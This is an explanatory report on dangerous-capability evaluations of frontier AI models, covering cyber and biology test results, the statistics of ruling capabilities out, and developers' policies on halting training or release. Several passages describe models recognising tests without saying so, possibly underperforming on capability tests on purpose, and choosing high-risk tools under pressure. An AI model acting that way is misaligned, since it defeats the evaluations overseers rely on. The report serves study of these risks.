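# What should happen when an evaluation finds a dangerous AI capability: halting training, government approval and reporting the training setup

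## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what can follow from one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could materially contribute to severe, large-scale harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network on its own. Developers aim these tests at frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies run many of the tests themselves, and outside groups, including government institutes, run others. When a result is worrying, somebody has to decide whether training continues, who may use the model and who else should know. The options depend a good deal on how far along in development the model is when the result arrives.

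### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights little by little so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model or train it further. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Evaluators can test a checkpoint while training continues.

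The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and filter data. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad general knowledge. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. One method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. A person may judge the outputs, or a program may check whether a maths answer is right or code works. Another method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so these stages overlap.

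The company then adds filters, tools and an interface. Its staff may start using the model, for instance to write code, before or without a public release. This is called internal deployment. The company can release the model by offering access through its servers while keeping the weights, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

The size of a training run is its training compute, the total arithmetic it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One operation is a single addition or multiplication. For the usual kind of language model a standard approximation for pretraining is

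$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust that weight takes about four more. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can work this figure out before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet, which makes it a convenient trigger for rules. It is a rough guide to danger, though. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and the formula counts neither.

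Tests can take place at almost any point along this path. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed starting before a large training run, by testing earlier models and small experimental ones and forecasting what the planned model will be able to do. They also wanted tests at regular intervals during the run, before deployment (possibly including internal deployment), and again after release, since users find new ways of prompting a model and developers update it. They warned against relying on a single test at the end, because testing a model fine-tuned for safety may reveal little about the base model.

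### What the tests measure

In the Virology Capabilities Test, a biology evaluation, evaluators compare a model's accuracy on virology questions with that of human experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applied it and two related biology tests to the Code World Model, which scored about level with the human experts and below the best openly available models. The comparison with open models matters when deciding whether to release a model, because a release adds less risk if people can already download a stronger one.

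Frontier models score higher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. This does not show that a novice with such a model could produce a pathogen. An attacker would also need materials, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the strength of that barrier as hard to assess. Several developers nevertheless added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

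Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, built a simulated corporate network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

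The score of 3 out of 10 would probably have been higher with a larger token budget, since AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at the cap. The budget is part of elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do, including through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. But the simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

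The result also depended on which checkpoint was tested. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of a public dispute about the model's strength to some people citing scores from the early version and others citing scores from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Still, if a developer tests only an early checkpoint, the results may not hold for the later one it releases.

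Evaluation results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the 8 months it had estimated in November 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded both trends.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers also often get restricted access to the model, little information about it and little time. These limits make them more likely to miss a capability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests in general could not rule out a harmful capability. Finding no dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence of its absence than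 it looks, which complicates any rule that ties a response to a fixed capability threshold.

### Two distinctions that change the response

A capability test doesn't show whether a model would do the harmful thing of its own accord. That tendency, called propensity, needs different tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated tools that stood in for dangerous abilities and recorded whether the models used them. Under pressure, the models frequently chose the high-risk tools, even though they lacked the skill to carry out such actions unaided. A model can therefore have dangerous tendencies without dangerous abilities, or the reverse. Good behaviour gives only limited reassurance about misuse, since a human can supply the intent. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming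 that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself.

It also matters whether testers switched the safeguards off. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 80% of a set of dangerous questions with no safeguards, and to 2% with its refusals and filters working. The 2% applies to customers who use the model through the company's servers, assuming they don't find a way around the filters. For anyone who steals the weights or downloads openly published ones, the figure is closer to 80%, because the filters are separate software and further training can remove the refusals. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended testing both with and without safeguards. A low score with safeguards on may justify a release, but it doesn't reduce the need to protect the weights.

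### From a result to a decision

The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described how test results should inform decisions. If results were sufficiently concerning, they wrote, a developer should delay a planned training run or pause one in progress. The developer should then study why the capability had appeared and change the architecture, the data or the training tasks to address the cause, not merely to improve the test score. A developer that still lacked confidence could train a smaller or weaker model instead.

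To make a pause easier to bear, the paper suggests that companies have other useful work ready for the idle chips and avoid firm promises to customers or investors about release dates. It also suggests that, in a mature system of governance, a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. The paper does not specify how concerning a result must be to justify a pause, or what evidence would allow a paused run to resume.

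Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to determine whether a model is safe to release and, if so, with what restrictions. They favoured gradual release, with wider access as evidence of safety builds up and the option of withdrawing the model at any time. They also proposed security measures against insiders, outside attackers and the model itself. These included isolating the model from networks and requiring two people to authorise any change to the systems that run it.

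They also wanted developers to report worrying results to other developers, outside parties or regulators, and imagined a regulator keeping a list of banned training approaches. But they worried that competitors who heard about a strong result could conclude they were falling behind and be tempted to cut corners, and that details of how testers drew out an ability could help someone else do the same. As a compromise, they suggested that developers reporting to each other announce that a model had passed a high capability threshold and hold back the rest until deployment. For unexpected problems with a model's behaviour, they would share a high-level description of the training, with more detail only if a particular class of methods was to blame.

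### What experts said in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, reports a survey of experts on what AI companies should do. Of the 92 experts invited from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. Fifty of them (98%) agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the other answered "I don't know". Forty-seven (92%) agreed that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", two disagreed and two were neutral. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett), a proposal from later in 2023, gives the share who supported pausing as 93%.

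Company staff supported pausing less strongly than the other respondents, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Among all respondents, 98% supported outside audits of models, about 78% supported registering large training runs with a government body, and 73% supported notifying one before deployment. Only 16 of the 38 people who answered (42%) thought companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models. None of the 50 statements was about whether a government should have to give permission. A respondent suggested reporting the data and computing power behind a large run, but this was not one of the statements, so nobody voted on it.

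The survey is small and dates from April and May 2023, before the models and most of the company policies now under debate. Schuett and colleagues chose people they considered experts, probably favouring those they already knew, and did not ask for reasons. They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. On the pausing question, for example, two people can both endorse a pause for "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities and disagree about every actual case. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, a post about two later reviews of the paper, raises the possibility that consensus was overstated and calls for a new survey with more careful sampling and questions. The 92% is decent evidence that specialists in 2023 considered pausing a respectable idea, but it doesn't establish when a developer should pause.

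### The possible responses

A developer can combine most of the available responses. Alaga and Schuett, for example, propose that after a single failed test, a developer stop training the model, isolate it, reduce access to similar models already in use and notify other developers.

| Response | What the developer does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with safeguards | Trains or releases the model with refusals, filters and monitoring | Reduce misuse by customers |
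| Restrict access | Limits the model to vetted users or its own staff | Keep the ability from unknown users |
| Secure the weights | Isolates the model and tightens protection against theft | Stop anyone from running it without safeguards |
| Halt training | Stops a run, or delays a planned one, until it meets a restart condition | Prevent the capability from outgrowing the safeguards |
| Notify others | Tells other developers, an auditor or a government about the result | Let others prepare, or check their own models |
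| Seek approval | Waits for a public authority's permission before further training or release | Put the decision outside the company |
| Report the training setup | Discloses the data, computing power, algorithms and training stages | Help others find the cause and avoid repeating it |

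## How strong must the evidence be before a developer has to act?

After a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer may have good evidence that the model has the capability, good evidence that it lacks it, or too little evidence either way. Response rules differ mostly in how they treat the unclear case, which has come up repeatedly with recent models.

One possible rule is that a developer has to act only once tests have shown that the model has the dangerous capability. Whoever wants a halt or extra safeguards then bears the burden of proof, and work continues if the tests are weak or unfinished. The opposite rule is that the developer has to act unless tests have shown that the model lacks the capability. The developer then bears the burden of proof, so weak tests become a reason to act. The choice affects how thoroughly developers test, because a company gains nothing from thorough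 testing under the first rule, while the second requires it to at least run tests before its model is cleared. It may still be tempted to run tests that don't bring out the model's full ability.

Anthropic has used a version of the stricter rule. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes a policy that required the company to strengthen its safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, proposes a similar rule in its template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A developer that cannot show with reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a hazardous capability should add the necessary safeguards, halting development and deployment as needed until they are in place.

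Under the stricter rule, no strong model may eventually pass, because showing that a capability is absent gets harder as models improve. A developer's failure to clear a particular model would then be little evidence that the model has the capability. How serious this problem is depends largely on what counts as "reasonably strong" evidence of absence.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Take a model that fails a task in all 20 of its attempts. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the model succeeds with probability $q$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

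$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all 20 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%. If it fails all 60, the bound is about 5%. Testers need 299 attempts, all failures, to get the bound down to 1%.

A 14% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. Ten attempts at that rate give a 78% chance of at least one success. Retrying is easy when the task is to break into a computer remotely, but much harder when each failure takes up weeks of laboratory work. The number of clean attempts a developer should ask for therefore depends on the threat.

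Published error bars can understate this uncertainty. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its report on testing that model, warns that its confidence intervals may be too narrow when a success rate is near 0% and the attempts are few. OpenAI computes the intervals by repeatedly sampling from the recorded attempts. If every attempt failed, every sample contains only failures, and the interval has zero width.

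More attempts reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. After 600 failed attempts, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 0.5%, but only with the elicitation methods the testers used. This is why OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Test results are also harder to interpret if the model can recognise a test. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, quotes the company's finding that the model can often distinguish tests from real use, even when its output doesn't mention this. The model had improved on Anthropic's measure of how often it voiced such awareness, but the company considered that result confounded because the model can recognise tests without saying so. The commentary predicts that later models will get better at spotting tests and mention it less.

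The passage is not evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 failed a test on purpose, which is different from noticing one. The finding matters most for tests of propensity, because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In a capability test, the worry is that a model might hold back, and twenty deliberate failures would look the same as twenty genuine ones. Fine-tuning the model on the task may make holding back harder. Testers can also check whether the model does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty. Neither method is conclusive, which is another reason to set the alarm at a capability level some way below the one that causes concern.

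### Warning levels and safety margins

Under METR's template, a developer whose models are well behind the frontier first runs cheap benchmarks and compares the scores with cut-offs set well below the level of human experts and leading models. If a model reaches any cut-off, the developer begins fuller testing. One of the benchmarks, ProtocolQA, tests models on how to fix faulty laboratory protocols. For its multiple-choice version, the template lists scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but leaves the cut-off blank for the developer to fill in.

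In the fuller tests, evaluators look for tasks that the model fails but that anyone with the hazardous capability could very likely do. The model must fail even after elicitation as thorough as a malicious person with its weights might attempt. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which capabilities the developer has ruled out.

Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must also write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The safety case must establish that the next round of scaling will not take the model past a threshold for which safeguards are missing, and a third party must approve it. The developer halts frontier development if continuing would exceed what the approved safety case allows, or if it still cannot confirm four weeks after the tests begin that its security matches the model's capabilities.

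Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a developer publishes early-warning thresholds for each hazardous capability, meaning scores below which it is confident that the model lacks the capability. It also publishes the scores it would expect from a model that has the capability. The gap between the two is the safety margin, for which the template gives no figure. METR cautions that the template's later stages may not be adequate for the companies with the most advanced models.

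A rough figure follows from how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. Assume that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, a little faster than AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. If the developer tests every three months, the growth between tests is

$$2^{3/4} \approx 1.7$$

A model that just misses the warning level at one test could therefore complete tasks 1.7 times as long by the next.

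The margin also has to cover weak elicitation. If a determined outsider could get the model to complete tasks 1.5 times as long as the testers managed, the two factors multiply to about 2.5. A developer worried about tasks that take a human expert 40 hours should then act when its own tests show 16 hours. If it needs two more months to get safeguards working, and training continues in the meantime, the warning level drops to about 11 hours. (The 1.5, the 40 hours and the two months are only for illustration.)

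METR's template requires new tests at least every six months, and whenever a model has four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives similar triggers. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither relative to Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic's policy did not require new evaluations, though the company ran some automated ones voluntarily. Six months is a long gap at the current pace. Capability grows 1.7-fold in that time at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, and 2.8-fold at four months per doubling.

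These calculations assume smooth growth, but a single new model can jump ahead of the trend, as two did in AISI's cyber tests. A developer can widen the margin to allow for jumps, but it will then flag more models that turn out to be harmless.

### Weighing the danger against the cost of acting

Whether a false alarm is worth risking depends on what it costs and what a missed danger would cost. A simple rule from decision theory is to act if

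$$p \times H \times r > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the danger is real, $H$ is the harm if it is, $r$ is the share of that harm that acting would avert, and $C$ is the cost of acting. The break-even probability is $C/(H \times r)$.

Suppose a halt costs \$0.5 billion and would avert 20% of a \$1 trillion harm ($r = 0.2$). The break-even probability is then 0.25%, and the developer should halt if it thinks the chance of real danger is higher. If the halt would avert only 2% of the harm, perhaps because rivals carry on, the break-even probability rises to 2.5%. These inputs are invented, and realistic ones would be very uncertain. The calculation is still useful because it shows how strongly the threshold depends on $r$, which is a property of the response, not of the model.

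A cheaper response needs less evidence. If filters cost \$20 million and avert 10% of the same harm, they are worth having at any probability above 0.02%. A developer can therefore reasonably add filters on evidence too weak to justify a halt, so it makes little sense to require the same standard of proof for every response.

The rule also gives an idea of how good a test must be before a clean result can justify carrying on. Say the developer starts out 5% confident that the model is dangerous, and that its test flags 60% of dangerous models and, wrongly, 10% of safe ones. If the test does not flag the model, the probability that it is dangerous becomes

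$$p = \frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 2.3\%$$

That is about nine times the break-even figure of 0.25%, so the developer should halt even though the result was clean. A clean result would bring $p$ below 0.25% only if the test flagged about 96% of dangerous models. If the halt would avert only 2% of the harm, however, the break-even figure rises to 2.5%. The same clean result then leaves $p$ just below break-even, and the developer may continue. Expected value therefore supports putting the burden of proof on the developer when the possible harm is very large and the response works, but the case is much weaker when the response achieves little.

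This reasoning can be taken too far, because a large enough $H$ justifies a halt at almost any probability above zero, even for models that nobody has a specific reason to suspect. $C$ should also include the harm to other people when a useful model arrives late, such as slower medical research. The person estimating $p$ often works for the company that would have to halt. That company bears much of $C$ and only a small part of $H$, so its break-even probability will be higher than everyone else's.

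### Acting without proof in biology

Developers have already applied precautionary triggers to biological risks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter safeguards than it had used for earlier models. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model reached this threshold. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic judged that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

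The safeguards included classifiers (separate models that screen prompts and answers for help with biological weapons) and tighter protection of the weights. Anthropic left open the option of dropping them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. It had begun preparing them after the previous model's release, partly to have them ready before a model needed them and partly to start finding their faults. Preparing early makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence, because the developer does not have to delay a release while it builds the safeguards.

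Two months later OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate software, as "High" for biological and chemical capability. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of this, and the test results were indeed mixed:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Fixing faulty laboratory protocols (open-ended questions) | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
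| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | Above the 63% of an 80th-percentile PhD expert, below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who have laboratory experience, but that it still made errors which could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

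OpenAI gave the rating mainly because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of small gains can take a model across it even if no single gain looks important. This reasoning is sensible, because comparing each model only with the one before can miss that build-up. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, even though the company could not be sure of the danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, praises the rating in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. OpenAI then used the same precautionary wording for a version of GPT-5 in its *GPT-5* system card.

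In both cases the developer added safeguards and released the model. The ratings are therefore good evidence that companies will accept moderate burdens without proof, but they don't show that companies would also accept a halt without it.

By September 2026 Anthropic had separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare expertise needed to develop novel ones. In its summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively" treated that way. In its summary for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold.

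Anthropic assumes that Opus 5.5 has the lesser capability, but it relied on expert judgement to conclude that the model does not reach CB-2, the greater one. Experts found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature by relying on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that non-expert users did not notice.

That judgement has become harder to make. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called its finding that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Opus 5.5 performs about as well on these tests as Mythos 5.1, which made modest gains over Mythos 5. Anthropic did not treat CB-2 as all or nothing, and restricted Opus 5.5 more broadly than ordinary CB-1 models by limiting access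 to biology research abilities that could be used for good or harm.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three judged the model inadequate and were a random sample of suitable experts, as many as 63% of such experts could disagree (the 95% upper bound). The review also says that elicitation may have been weak in a test of designing RNA sequences, where it estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. It found no sign that Anthropic had asked third parties to check its conclusion.

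Expert opinion matters so much because models now do too well on many of the automated tests. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, the CB-2 evaluations have shifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". Beyond biology, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic based its judgement about automated AI research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because its models had saturated most of the relevant tests.

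Developers can also change how a threshold is defined. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet. A precautionary rule protects less if the developer can raise the threshold as models approach it.

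### A laboratory trial with novices

The biology ratings rest largely on written tests and expert opinion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what novices could do in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models included Claude Opus 4, and the researchers had access to versions without the safety classifiers.

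The main measure was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference. The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results across tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

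This is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn an average novice into a competent virologist in two months. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The results are also a reason not to read too much into benchmarks, since models that outscored experts on written virology questions gave novices at most a modest advantage in the lab.

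The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous help. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, by a standard approximation, to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. A determined attacker might use the models better. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one complete project, none of which the participants had to do.

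If developers had to act only on proof of the capability, the trial would have given Anthropic and OpenAI no reason to add safeguards in 2025. If they had to act unless they could rule the capability out, they would have kept the safeguards, because the results are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success. The trial should lower anyone's estimate of $p$ for novices using those models, but probably not to the fraction of a percent at which cheap safeguards stop being worthwhile.

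The results also came too late for the original decisions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the trial ended that August, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can use such trials to correct their assumptions about their next model, but at the current pace they will usually have to decide about a new model before anyone has run a trial on it.

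## What have developers promised to do when a threshold is reached?

Developers try to decide how they will respond to a dangerous-capability evaluation before they have a valuable model waiting for release. They set out their plans in a frontier safety policy, which states the capability thresholds, how the company will test for them and what it will do when a model reaches one. Each company writes its own policy and can change it, and the promises about training differ a good deal between companies.

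### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

METR worked out the basic idea in early 2023, with advisers including the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explains it in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). A company identifies which capabilities it would be unprepared to handle safely if its models had them today, then promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains them. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company must ensure that the model reliably refuses to do so and have enough security to prevent theft of the weights. If those safeguards are not ready, the company halts work on more capable models until they are.

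People can agree to such a promise without agreeing on how fast AI will advance. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away would expect the promise to require nothing of them until then. Painter also reports that the promises changed priorities inside companies. Managers tend to put building products ahead of security and safety, but they hire more people for security and safety once a missing safeguard could delay the next model. METR helps companies write these policies, so Painter has seen this up close, but he also has an interest in the idea working.

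Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish policies with thresholds for severe risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can easily keep this second promise by setting them high.

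Nineteen months later, METR reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a policy. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not.

### Which companies promised to stop

METR looked for two separate promises in each policy. One is to stop developing a model if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and the other is to stop its release. The table sorts the twelve companies by what METR found in December 2025.

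| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Development and release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 |
| Release only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

The list includes G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, and Naver, based in South Korea, but no Chinese developer. Anthropic's entry refers to a version the company has since replaced.

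The table records whether a policy contains a halt condition, not how easily a model would meet it. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. It has separate levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

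Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its "critical" threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. It bases its thresholds on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. That wording leaves some doubt about whether a scenario still counts if a rival's model already makes it possible.

xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmark scores. A score is easier for outsiders to check than a judgement about "heightened risk", but it is only as good as the benchmark, and xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may" use. METR found a condition for halting release in xAI's policy but none for halting development. A worrying result halfway through a training run would therefore not oblige xAI to stop the run.

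### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the lower level, "High", makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous. If the danger involves biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. Training can continue, with tighter security.

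The upper level, "Critical", covers capabilities that could create a new kind of threat. In cyber, for instance, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so specifying them isn't enough to end the halt. But OpenAI never says how sure it must be that the safeguards work. For that reason, the blog AI Lab Watch concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment", though it thought this version clearer than the first.

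OpenAI also interprets its own framework when deciding which safeguards it requires. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cyber. Safety experts claimed that the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards are required only when a model has both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown the second.

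The framework's text offers support to both sides. Its description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with", but the list of required safeguards beside that description has no such condition. A developer can settle a disagreement like this in its own favour without changing the policy's text.

Under the framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

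This is narrower than a general right to match competitors, because a rumour about a rival is not enough. But the safeguards of the least careful company at that level can still become the reference point. Suppose that OpenAI's filters block 98% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. If OpenAI cut its own figure to 70%, it would still meet the condition of being more protective. Only its judgement about overall risk would stand in the way, and outsiders would find that hard to check. (The percentages are invented.)

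In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. By August 2026, it had disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting the framework and had begun requiring its most capable training runs to use a new form of monitoring that increased computing by roughly 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical.

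OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains its formal policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new procedure in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. OpenAI now also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

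These reviews could catch problems that a single threshold would miss, because a model goes through them whatever its score. But the post is vague about who makes the final decision. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, whereas the 2025 framework makes that group responsible for assessing the safeguards.

### What Anthropic removed in 2026

The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop training or deploying such models, whatever other companies were doing.

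Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is that the developer of a model that could help well-funded teams create novel biological weapons should be able to argue strongly that neither its users nor anyone who steals its weights would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

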